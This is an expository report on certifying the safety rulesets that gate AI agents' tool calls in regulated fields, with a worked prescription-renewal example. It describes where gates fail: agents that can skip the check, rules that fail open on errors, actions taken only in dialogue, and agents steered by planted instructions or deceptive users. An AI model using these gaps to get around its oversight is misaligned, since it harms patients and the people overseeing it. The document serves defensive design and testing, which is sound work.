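# Who Should Certify the Safety Rulesets That Gate AI Agents in Regulated Domains

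## What a safety ruleset for an AI agent is, and who has a stake in it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as those for looking up a record, filling in a form or placing an order. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which may take different steps when given the same request twice. In medicine or banking, a wrong step can injure someone or break the law, so developers often put a check between the agent and its tools. The check applies a safety ruleset, a versioned set of rules that determines whether a proposed action goes ahead, stops, or goes to a person for a decision. The point in the software where this happens, before the action takes effect, is called the gate. The company that writes the rules may not be the one that built the agent or the one that uses it. In that case, someone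 has to vouch for the rules, and there is no agreement yet on who that should be.

In Utah, for example, a company called Doctronic has run an AI system since January 2026 that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The system can then renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if it is on a list of 192 drugs that excludes controlled substances. If the name on the bottle does not match the patient's, the request stops. If the prescription network Surescripts has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. A request that passes every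 check goes to the pharmacy, although for the first 250 patients a physician reviews each renewal before it is sent.

Rules like these can fail in two ways. A missed block lets through an unsafe action, such as a renewal that causes a dangerous drug interaction. A false block stops a safe action, such as a renewal the patient needs, and the patient may run out of medicine as a result.

Doctronic wrote its own rules and built them into its system. If a specialist company had instead written the rules and sold them to a hospital chain, an online pharmacy and Doctronic, that company would be a ruleset supplier. Its customers would be relying on rules they had not written and might not fully understand.

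### What separates a ruleset from training and from written policy

Developers also train models to avoid harmful actions and write instructions into the text the model reads. These measures make a bad action less likely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (2026) argues that changing the odds of each path an agent might take is not enforcement, because nothing stops a forbidden action once the agent proposes it. A gate can stop the action if the agent cannot bypass the gate. The same paper distinguishes software in which the agent chooses whether to call the check from software in which every action must pass through it. A certificate for a ruleset would be of little use where the agent can skip the check.

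*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the enforced kind. It intercepts each proposed action and compares it with the rules in a check that runs outside the language model. It blocks the action if the rules forbid it, if no rule covers it, or if the check itself fails. An attacker who plants instructions in a document may still persuade the agent to attempt something forbidden, but the prototype will block the attempt. The prototype does not protect the agent's reasoning, so an agent under attack can still misuse anything the rules permit.

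The ruleset is not always this separate from the model. *Agentao* (2026) maps every proposed tool call to one of three fixed outcomes: allow, ask for confirmation, or deny. But *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) includes a sample rule for destructive computer commands that combines a fixed rule with a second opinion from a language model. A certifier would have to test that second model too. Rule languages also differ in what they can express.

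A ruleset is also narrower than a company's written policy. A bank's manual may require approval for large payments, but the gate needs a rule a computer can apply, such as the *Three-Pillar* framework's example of sending any payment above a threshold to a person. Somebody has to choose the threshold and decide whether ten small payments to one account count as a large one. Standards also leave such details open. As Joshi and colleagues point out, AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires a firm to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions" but leaves the mechanism to the firm. Two firms could meet that objective with very different rules.

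### The parties, and what each knows and controls

Where separate organisations fill the roles, knowledge and control divide roughly as follows.

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ruleset supplier | The purpose of each rule and its results in the supplier's own tests; seldom the patients or customers | The wording of the rules and the release of updates |
| Agent developer | How the agent behaves and what data it passes to the gate | The model, its tools, and whether an action can bypass the gate |
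| Deployer (the hospital, bank or other organisation that puts the agent to work) | Its own patients or customers, local practice, complaints | Whether to use the agent, its settings, often when to install an update |
| Professional in charge | The individual case, if it reaches them | The decision on actions the gate sends to a person |
| Regulator | What applicants, incident reports and inspections bring to light | Permission to sell or operate |
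| Insurer | Past claims and what the policyholder discloses | The price and terms of cover |
| Affected person | Their own symptoms or finances; rarely the rules | Consent, complaints, legal action |

No party in the table sees both the reasoning behind a rule and its effect on a particular patient. If a rule fails to block an action it should have, the deployer may not recognise the failure without knowing what the rule was for, and the supplier may not learn of it unless the deployer reports it.

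Responsibility can be unclear even within a single firm. Joshi and colleagues describe financial companies where the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy, and nobody can reconstruct who authorised a disputed action. They also describe firms that gradually relaxed an agent's confirmation requirements until it had the powers of a high-risk system but was still supervised like a cautious pilot project. An outside supplier adds another organisation, with its own staff and reasons for changing a rule.

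In Utah, one company, Doctronic, develops the system, writes its rules and deploys it, but who is responsible for what is still contested. Under the Utah Department of Commerce agreement, Doctronic takes full responsibility for monitoring and operating its system, and patients keep every legal remedy against it. The state licensing division promises not to pursue a physician who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Pharmacists can send any renewal to a Doctronic physician, and patients can ask for one at any point. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI. It is unclear whether the company carries the responsibility that a signing doctor would. The courts "have not worked that out", the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for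 AI* (2026).

The public bodies disagree as well. On April 20, 2026, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter urging the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the agencies sent the next day, says that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the board's letter. About three months into the pilot, the department's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but disclosed that outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities. A licensed practitioner was still authorising every renewal then, so the clean record mostly reflects the rules and the practitioners together and is weak evidence about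 the rules alone.

By October 2026, the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI also had pilots, and two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

### Verification, validation, certification, accreditation

Verification checks that software does what its specification says. Validation checks that the specification, once carried out, is safe and useful in real use. Take the Utah rule on mismatched doses. To verify it, a tester could feed in a thousand records in which the newer prescription has a different dose and confirm that all thousand go to a clinician. Validation asks whether a dose mismatch is the right thing to look for. Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the Utah list, can harm a fetus. A ruleset that consisted of the dose check alone would pass a renewal for a woman who had become pregnant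 since her last visit, and it would be working exactly as written. (Doctronic's questions about recent medical changes are there to catch such cases, and they need validating in turn.)

UpDoc is an app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take, following a plan that their clinician sets. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc distinguishes between verification and validation of future changes. Verification means automated tests with a required pass rate of 100%. Validation means review by clinical experts, compatibility checks and, depending on the risk, studies of how people use the software.

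Both activities require a written account of what the software should do. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) complains that FDA, in its latest thinking on generative AI (AI that produces text or other open-ended output), discusses at length how to measure such devices but says nothing about how makers should set the requirements that determine the pass marks. This matters for rulesets because the rules are themselves a specification, and a test against the supplier's own text can only verify them.

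Certification is a formal statement that something meets a requirement, and the certifier is whoever makes it. Its value depends on the requirement. A certificate that the rules run as specified covers verification but does not protect the pregnant patient. Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent and independent, and it does not certify any ruleset. Marketing authorisation is a regulator's permission to sell a product for its intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions the regulator has authorised.

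### Four things a certifier can certify

A medical licence certifies a physician, who is then responsible for each prescription they write. Nobody certifies the prescriptions individually.

Other schemes assess the firm's staff, procedures and record. US bank supervision tends to take this approach. Joshi and colleagues report that the federal banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, their April 2026 guidance on model risk, but affirmed that each bank remains responsible for governing the systems it uses.

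Medical device regulators mostly authorise finished products. For example, the FDA cleared UpDoc's patient app, clinician portal and dosing rules together as one device. Those rules are close to a safety ruleset. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the clinician sets the maximum dose and the blood glucose targets, and software locks prevent inappropriate dose increases when a patient reports new symptoms.

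A third-party ruleset is a component, meaning a part that goes into other companies' products. A certificate for the firm, the ruleset or the product does not cover the other two, because a well-run firm can publish a bad rule and a good rule can fail inside a product that gives it the wrong data.

### Why a third-party ruleset fits badly

FDA set out its current thinking on generative AI devices in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper nonetheless indicates that evaluation should focus on "the final user-facing device" (quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026), not on the foundation model, the general-purpose AI underneath, on its own. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly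 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device's manufacturer must do the evaluating, and FDA proposes no separate framework for agents.

Component suppliers would get a smaller role. FDA suggests a voluntary device master file, through which the developer of a foundation model would file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite. The file might describe the model's safety guardrails, but it would not authorise the model for any medical use (Hall Render, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight*, 2026). The proposal concerns models, but a ruleset supplier would be in a similar position.

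There is good reason to judge the whole product. A rule that stops a renewal when two drugs interact works only if the product gives the gate a complete list of the patient's medicines, which the ruleset's supplier cannot guarantee. But there is also a case for examining the ruleset separately. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that a rule layer outside the agent can be analysed, tested and adjusted without changing the agent. In 1,000 simulated robot trials, their layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. This supports separate verification, but it is much weaker evidence about validation, which depends on real patients, real data and what the deployer does with cases the gate has stopped.

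Updates to the rules make the mismatch worse. When researchers discover a new drug interaction, a supplier will want to revise its rules, perhaps within days, and one release may reach dozens of products that were authorised with the older version. Hall Render lists guardrails among the parts of a device whose updates can alter how it behaves. FDA lets makers clear some changes in advance by listing them in a predetermined change control plan, but each plan applies to a particular device.

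None of the American regimes described above certifies a third-party safety ruleset on its own. FDA reviews devices, and the banking agencies hold the bank responsible. Utah comes closest to judging rules directly. The state wrote Doctronic's safety protocol into a contract, and the Office's director must approve any changes in writing. Yet the Utah Department of Commerce agreement expressly disclaims any endorsement or approval. Utah waived legal requirements so that the pilot could run, and FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). These examples cover only American medicine and banking. Regulators elsewhere may do more, and private certifiers may fill part of the gap.

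A hospital that wants to buy a ruleset today therefore has to ask how anyone can validate it for the agent it will govern and the patients affected, how the supplier and the user control which version is running, and who is liable when a certified rule allows a harmful action.

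## How a ruleset decides whether an agent may act

This example is invented, and its medical thresholds are only illustrative. A clinic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions for high blood pressure. The agent talks to the patient, reads the clinic's records and then calls a tool named submit_renewal, which sends the prescription to a pharmacy. A ruleset supplier has written five rules for that call.

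```
RULESET bp-renewal, version 1.0
Applies to: submit_renewal(patient, drug, daily_dose)

R1 Drug list      IF drug is not lisinopril, losartan or amlodipine
                  THEN block
R2 Maximum dose   IF daily_dose is above the maximum for the drug
                     (lisinopril: 40 mg)
                  THEN block
R3 Interactions   IF a medicine on the patient's list interacts with drug
                  THEN block
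R4 Lab result     UNLESS the record holds a potassium result from the
                     last 12 months between 3.5 and 5.0 mmol/L
                  escalate to a clinician
R5 New symptoms   IF the patient reports a new symptom
                  THEN escalate to a clinician

If no rule fires: allow.    If several fire: block outranks escalate.
Any other tool that changes a record: block.
```

Two patients, Ruth and Dennis, each ask for another 90 days of lisinopril.

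| Rule | Ruth | Dennis |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Drug list | Lisinopril: pass | Lisinopril: pass |
| R2 Maximum dose | 20 mg a day: pass | 20 mg a day: pass |
| R3 Interactions | Also takes atorvastatin: pass | Also takes spironolactone: block |
| R4 Lab result | 4.3, four months ago: pass | 4.9, 14 months ago: escalate |
| R5 New symptoms | None: pass | Dizziness: escalate |
| Outcome | Allow | Block |

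Ruth's renewal goes to the pharmacy, but Dennis's does not, because spironolactone, a diuretic, can raise potassium to a dangerous level in someone who also takes lisinopril.

### From the tool call to the record

A gate must intercept an agent's tool call before it can evaluate it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a gate that does this from outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes how the gate intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and evaluates each request. Joshi and colleagues' prototype reduces each call to who is acting, what the action is, and what it acts on.

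The call contains only a patient, a drug and a dose, so the gate has to get the other facts elsewhere. If R5 relied on the agent's note that the patient has no new symptoms, an agent that forgot to ask could still pass. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

Users can mislead a gate too. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates that read the database of a simulated airline. In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them. The clinic's gate can likewise read Dennis's potassium result from the record, but it has to rely on Dennis to report that he is dizzy.

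Next, the gate evaluates each rule. If Dennis's medicine list fails to load, R3 passes, because it only prohibits interacting medicines and the gate finds none. R4 requires a good laboratory result, so it escalates if the result is missing. Yu and colleagues build their system around this difference and prefer requirements to prohibitions wherever a policy calls for confirmation or authorisation. A safer R3 would require a medicine list that the patient confirmed today, with no interacting medicine on it.

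Designers also disagree about what should happen when a rule produces an error. AWS's gate uses Cedar, an open-source rule language that skips any rule that produces one, so a prohibition that fails because data is missing has no effect on the decision. According to Cedar's documentation, the designers considered refusing the request instead, but worried that an application with 100 working rules might suddenly refuse everything because the 101st had an error. Reddy and colleagues also let the action through if a gate crashes. Joshi and colleagues refuse it. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) do the same by running Cedar inside software that blocks the agent when an error occurs. In the clinic, refusing everything for an afternoon would delay many renewals, while skipping R3 could injure someone. A certifier would need to know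 how the gate handles errors, which the text of the five rules does not specify.

Three rules match Dennis's renewal request, and they lead to two different outcomes, block and escalate. Because block outranks escalate, the gate stops the renewal and no clinician hears about his dizziness. If escalate outranked block, a clinician would see his case, but clinicians would also receive requests for drugs that are not on the list whenever the patient had a new symptom or an overdue test. Cedar has a fixed ranking in which a matching prohibition overrides any permission, and it denies any request that matches no permission. It returns only allow or deny, so a gate that uses it has to handle escalation separately. *Agentao* evaluates its hard safety checks before the ordinary rules. Joshi and colleagues write the ranking as a separate rule, which an auditor can read and ask who approved. In one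 of their examples, an organisation forbids the export of regulated data, a second rule permits it for an agent with a credential from a named compliance authority, and a third states that the permission outranks the ban.

The gate then carries out the decision. When Yu and colleagues' gate blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message that names the rule and quotes the policy sentence behind it, so that the agent can try something else. The agent may not find an alternative. In one of the airline tasks, Reddy and colleagues' gates repeatedly blocked the agent, and it failed all five attempts. Yu and colleagues also make each user confirmation valid for only one attempt, so if a confirmed change fails, the agent has to ask the user again before retrying.

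Last, the gate writes a record. Joshi and colleagues' prototype logs which rule matched, along with a hash of the rule files, a short fingerprint that shows which version was in force. It logs the names of the data fields but not their values. If a gate like this had let Dennis's renewal through, an investigator could establish that version 1.0 had allowed it, but could not see which medicines the gate had found on his list. Storing the values would let the investigator see them, but it would also create another copy of the patient's medical data.

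### Three kinds of rule

R1 to R4 are deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same answer. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for rules like these. A Policy Card is a versioned file in which each rule allows an action, denies it or requires escalation. The card also lists the evidence to log, the exceptions with their expiry dates, and the parts of official AI standards that each section addresses. One sample card, for an agent that makes bank payments, allows payments of up to 2,000 to a known payee if the identity, fraud and sanctions checks are clear, escalates payments of 1,000 or more to a new payee, and denies any payment with a sanctions match. A second card, for a medical triage assistant, denies all prescribing, so the clinic's renewal agent could not work under it.

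Mavračić tested the cards with a validator, a program that checks whether a card has all its required sections, whether its dates are in order and whether each rule has a permitted effect. The paper reports no trial with a live agent. Such a validator can pass a card whose rules leave gaps. None of the three payment rules printed in the paper covers a payment of 3,000 to a known payee with a low risk score, so the outcome would depend on the gate's default or on a rule elsewhere in the card.

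Joshi and colleagues use a richer language for their deontic policies, which cover duties as well as permissions and prohibitions. A permission can carry a duty. For example, a payments agent with treasury approval may make a large transfer but must then file a report with the US authorities. A dispensation waives the report for customers whom the law exempts. In Ruth's case, a policy could allow the renewal and require the agent to book her next potassium test. Dennis's case calls for a duty that follows a block, such as telling a clinician about his dizziness, but none of the published examples includes such a duty. The language can also apply a rule to a whole class, so R3 could name potassium-sparing diuretics as a group and cover any drug later added to it. The evaluation consists of five worked examples and a timing test, in which each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. It did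 not measure missed or false blocks.

Better evidence on deterministic rules comes from the simulated airline. Reddy and colleagues ran 50 customer service tasks five times each with GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive older model. Four handwritten gates raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%, because a forbidden change to a booking would often have spoiled the task. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers did not repeat that test. Yu and colleagues used the same airline with a small open-weight model. Their gate cut the share of the agent's record changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent made 116 changes instead of 353. These results are good evidence that a gate can enforce the rules it contains, but they come mostly from one simulated airline, whose written policy the researchers assumed was correct.

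Other rules concern the order of events. The clinic might require the agent to ask about symptoms before it submits a renewal. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a typical rule of this kind as one that permits an action only if a specific check came before it. Cedar evaluates each request separately, and Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that this limits it where the order of actions matters. Another component would have to record what the agent had already done.

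Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor that keeps the conversation's history as a series of events. At each event, it checks compliance with four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law: consent, use only for declared purposes, collection of no more data than necessary, and erasure on request. It can forward an action, block it, or remove a forbidden piece of data and check again. If a customer writes "I already consented to marketing yesterday", the monitor still blocks the marketing email unless the company's consent system has a record of that consent.

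They tested the monitor on four simulated agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and bank onboarding, with 400 attack dialogues each. The agents were set up to refuse nothing, so only the monitor could block a violation. Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for personal data in single messages, let through nearly all the attempts to get around consent. The monitor let no violation through and blocked no harmless dialogues, as long as it recognised every piece of personal data correctly. This result depends largely on that condition, because a monitor with perfect information catches every violation by design. When the researchers made it miss 10% of the data categories at random, up to 12% of the violations of a given type got through. When they made it detect absent categories at the same rate, false blocks rose to as much as 16%.

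R5 is harder to write as code. Dennis might say he feels "a bit wobbly" when he stands up, and a fixed list of symptoms may not include that phrase. A language model could judge whether he is describing a new symptom. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, illustrates the difference with a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Rhodes had four language models sort such conditions into those that code can settle and those that need a judge. Their answers matched almost perfectly on clear cases, but differed on 61% of the conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and US financial industry rules. On the rules of a working credit agent, all four tended to classify judgement calls as conditions that code can settle. A newer reasoning model did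 this for 92% of the judgement calls in those rules. Someone other than a single model should therefore decide which rules need a judge.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes a system that leaves the whole decision to a language model. The system extracts rules from a software project's design documents, arranges them with examples, and turns them into instructions for a model that judges each input and output of the application. Security engineers review the instructions before use. The researchers tested the system on two internal company applications, for human resources and computer security, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs each. GPT-4o, the most accurate model they tried as a judge, was right 68% to 73% of the time. The best model at extracting rules found 53% of those that engineers had identified in the human resources documents and 19% of those in the security documents.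 Kholkar and Ahuja present the system as a first line of defence that refers doubtful cases to people. Current models would probably score higher than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but an error rate near 30% would be far too high for a gate that makes the final decision on prescriptions.

Language-model judges may also raise too many alarms. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge reported policy violations in 77% of 207 cases, while human reviewers found them in 20%. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a checker that found 11 of 13 known exceptions to a lender's policy and wrongly flagged some rules. The lender can tolerate false alarms because an employee reviews each one, but in the clinic a false alarm could leave a patient without medicine.

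*ActGov* (2026) uses a language model only to extract facts and leaves the decision to fixed rules in code. For R5, the model would determine whether Dennis's message mentions a new symptom, and the rule would escalate his case if it does. The model can still misread the message, but if the gate logs the extracted fact, a reviewer can find the mistake.

### Why rulesets fail, and who could find out

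Some failures come from a wrong rule. A sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the code tests whether the amount is below 500, so the gate would block a refund of exactly $500. The supplier can catch this by testing values at the limit. Yu and colleagues found a worse error by replaying recorded conversations from a simulated telephone company. The company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the researchers' software turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The ban would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had gone well. A supplier could also test rules by replaying conversations, but would usually need recordings from the deployer.

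A rule can also pass verification and fail validation. R4 requires a potassium test for every drug on the list, although patients taking amlodipine do not normally need one. The clinic would keep receiving amlodipine patients with nothing wrong, and its clinicians would probably notice the problem before the supplier did. *ToolGuardian* (2026) states that "determinism is not the same as correctness". In Reddy and colleagues' airline setting, one handwritten gate that checked baggage changes was right in only 2 of the 42 cases it blocked.

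A missing rule is harder to spot because there is nothing to test. None of the five rules would catch lisinopril's risk in pregnancy. Mondl and colleagues worked with an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and with those in place their agent broke none of the 23. Mondl and colleagues translated more of the policy into Cedar and replayed the same 300 runs, and the larger ruleset blocked 167 of them. Most of the blocked runs may not have been dangerous, since the rules that fired most often across all their tests required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. Still, the result shows that an agent can follow every coded rule and break other parts of the policy. Clinicians at the deployer, or a certifier who writes test cases before looking at the ruleset, are best placed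 to find missing rules.

A correct rule can give the wrong result when its input data is false. If a cardiologist at another hospital prescribed Dennis's spironolactone and the clinic's list does not include it, R3 passes. His dizziness and his old potassium test still send him to a clinician, but a patient with a recent test and no symptoms would get the renewal. The supplier cannot detect this error by examining the rules, but the clinic could find it by comparing its lists with pharmacy records or asking patients what they take. If the clinic's list is complete but the agent's software sends only part of it to the gate, the agent's developer is responsible.

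Rules can also conflict. Yu and colleagues' software turned a shop's instruction to authenticate customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Their checks repair a rule that blocks itself like this. But two rules can each pass the checks and still block each other, and the gate loads such a pair without a warning. If two rules contradict each other about the same tool, the gate stops applying either of them to it, which removes both protections. A supplier can search its own ruleset for conflicts, but not the rules a customer adds later. If the clinic wrote a rule allowing a seven-day emergency supply so that nobody runs out, only the clinic could see that it conflicts with R3 and R4.

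Finally, an action may never reach the gate. According to the AWS Security Blog, AWS's enforcement covers the tool traffic that passes through its gateway, and any other gate has the same limit. Mondl and colleagues point out that their rules can stop tool calls but not something the agent does only in dialogue, so no rule about submit_renewal would prevent the agent from telling Dennis to double his dose. The supplier is very unlikely to discover such failures, because the gate's log doesn't record them. The agent's developer can look for them by reviewing every connection the agent has to other systems. The clinic can compare the prescriptions that pharmacies received with those in the gate's log, and read a sample of the conversations.

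## How a ruleset can be tested

The supplier usually tests a ruleset first at a desk, by comparing the rules with the law or guideline behind them, checking them against each other and running invented cases. The deployer can then run the gate without acting on its decisions, compare those decisions with its staff's, and later monitor the gate in live use. The desk tests are inexpensive and mostly verify the rules. Validation needs real patients or customers, which only the deployer has.

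### Comparing the rules with their source

Suppose the guideline behind R4, the clinic's potassium rule, calls for a test every year and another within two weeks of any dose change, but R4 contains only the yearly test. R4 would pass any check against its own text, and a patient whose dose doubled last month could get a renewal without the extra test. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that if a coded policy omits a required condition, the software enforcing it cannot recover the missing intent.

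Translating a long regulation by hand is slow, so several research groups have tried language models. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works. Its software splits a document into paragraphs and picks out those likely to contain a duty or a ban. A language model turns each into a record with fixed fields, such as who must act, under what conditions, with what exceptions, and what evidence would prove compliance. A second pass criticises and repairs the record. The software then merges duplicates, and a model marks the rules that a pass-or-fail test could check.

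The researchers ran the software on parts of the EU AI Act, the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the privacy rule for US health records (HIPAA) and Microsoft's internal AI standard. They report 427 distinct rules, 58.8% of them testable. The testable share was 86% for HIPAA and 33% for the EU AI Act.

For comparison, two people independently extracted rules from the same passages, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The software produced a rule for 55% of the relevant passages in the EU AI Act and 76% of those in HIPAA. The fields in its rules matched the human ones less well, with an average similarity of 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the document. In a separate comparison, the newer GPT-5 mini covered 94% of the passages, but the similarity was only 0.39. These scores do not mean that most of the rules were wrong,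 since two people can also describe the same duty differently, and the human raters agreed only moderately on whom a rule applies to. But the software repeatedly dropped qualifiers, mishandled exceptions inside exceptions, and blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall", which are serious errors for a gate.

Datla and colleagues also gave three of the HIPAA rules to an AI assistant and sent it 60 prompts, some disguised or built from several requests. Violations fell from 34% without the rules to 5% with them. A language model judged violations by comparing each answer with a description of the rule. The result is therefore evidence that the assistant followed the coded rules, but it provides little evidence about whether those rules match HIPAA.

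Test cases written by experts are a better check. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which specialists write ordinary, borderline and unusual cases with the correct answers, and a ruleset has to pass them all before anyone can deploy it. The specialists should work from the guideline, not the code. Someone who had read the guideline in the example would include a patient with a recent change of dose, and R4 would fail that case.

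Even a ruleset that translates its source perfectly will repeat the source's faults, such as outdated guidance. If a law is ambiguous, a tester can find two readings, but someone with authority has to choose between them.

### Checking the rules against each other

Software can find many defects without running any cases. It can list every pair of rules that can conflict over the same action, as R3 and R5 do in Dennis's case. The supplier can then ask a clinician whether the ranking resolves each conflict correctly.

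Defects of this kind are common in rules drafted by language models. Yu and colleagues checked each drafted rule against the list of tools and the data that each tool accepts. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for a simulated airline and 13% for a simulated shop. One draft required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only look up information, so an agent would have had to ask permission to check the status of a flight. When the researchers switched off the checks, most of the resulting rules could not work. Drafts from a stronger model still needed checking, because six of the 91 relied on data that the tool does not accept.

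Coverage can mean that every requirement in the source has at least one rule, as it does in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It can also mean that every rule applies in at least one test case. *ToolGuardian* recommends testing rule coverage and also running mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately introduces an error into a rule to see whether any test case fails. If someone changes the maximum dose of lisinopril from 40 mg to 400 mg and every case still passes, no case was testing the limit. Adding one patient on 40 mg and another on 41 mg would fix that.

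Updates need a further check, because a new rule can overturn decisions the old ruleset got right. *VEPA* (2026), which describes guardrails that change as failures come to light, calls this a regression. Suppose the supplier adds a rule that escalates any lisinopril renewal when the record does not say whether the patient is pregnant. The rule closes a dangerous gap, but it would also escalate renewals for every man whose record leaves that field empty. Rerunning the old cases would expose the mistake if they include such a man.

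All these checks can come close to proof, but only about the text of the rules.

### Simulated cases, and how many are enough

A tester who wants to know how often the gate lets unsafe renewals through can invent some and count the misses. If there are none, the true rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible. Let p be the true rate of missed blocks. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

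(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the gate catches all 300 unsafe renewals in a test, the tester can claim that it misses at most 1% of unsafe renewals. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 unsafe renewals with no misses. If the gate misses one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent. Dennis's case in 300 wordings is a good test of a language model that reads messages, but R3 receives the same two drugs as input each time and gives the same answer, so the 300 wordings count as only one trial of R3. The cases must also be representative, meaning that each kind appears in the test about as often as it does in practice. Invented cases rarely are, because people can only invent cases for dangers they have thought of.

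In simulated robot trials by Qin and colleagues, the safety layer rejected no permitted action. With roughly 500 permitted actions, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of false blocks. But each trial combined one of six robot skills with one of four environments, giving only 24 combinations, so many trials must have repeated much the same check. The researchers also put an unauthorised action into half of the trials and spread the other kinds of violation evenly, which they acknowledge would not happen in practice. The 0.6% bound therefore applies to their simulation and not to a factory.

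The proportion of unsafe cases matters even more for false blocks. For example, a gate might review 100,000 proposed actions, of which 1% are unsafe, and correctly classify 95% of the unsafe actions and 95% of the safe ones.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Gate allows | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

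Suppose a clinic's agent proposes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are unsafe, and the gate blocks 95% of the unsafe actions and 5% of the safe ones. The gate lets 50 unsafe actions through and blocks 4,950 safe ones, so only 950 of its 5,900 blocks, or 16%, are right. In a test where half of the cases are unsafe, 95% of the same gate's blocks would be right. A certificate that gives only the 95% figure would mislead the clinic about how much work wrong blocks would create. The gate would have to block fewer than 1% of safe actions, while still catching 95% of unsafe ones, for half of its blocks in the clinic to be right. Overall accuracy is also a misleading measure, because a gate that allowed every action would be 99% accurate in this clinic.

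A ruleset can also achieve a high block rate by blocking too much. Mondl and colleagues replayed the 300 medical-record runs, and their rules blocked 85 of the 86 that included an attempt to change a record. A gate that blocked every change would have stopped all 86. The researchers set out to measure how much of the written policy their rules covered and did not count false blocks, so the result does not show whether hospital staff could work with the rules. A useful set of test cases needs plenty of safe actions, including borderline ones, such as an action for a patient whose potassium result is exactly 5.0.

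### Testing the whole agent in healthcare and finance

A gate's results also depend on the agent behind it. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a readiness score for agents from 0 to 100 and tests it in healthcare and finance. The score is the geometric mean of four others, so one weak score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The four cover the agent's behaviour under test; the quality of its context, meaning its instructions, reference material, tools and guardrails; the evidence that it complies with the law; and its governance, such as a named owner, monitoring and a way to roll back changes. A disqualifying defect, such as a critical safety failure, caps the readiness score at 64, just below the minimum for release.

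The experiment tested 12 configurations, which combined two industries, three language models of increasing strength, and either a basic or a fuller context. Each configuration was scored on 25 conversation turns with deliberate traps, then given a ten-turn exam with different traps. All six configurations with the basic context failed the exam, as did the two that combined the weakest model with the fuller context. The other four passed.

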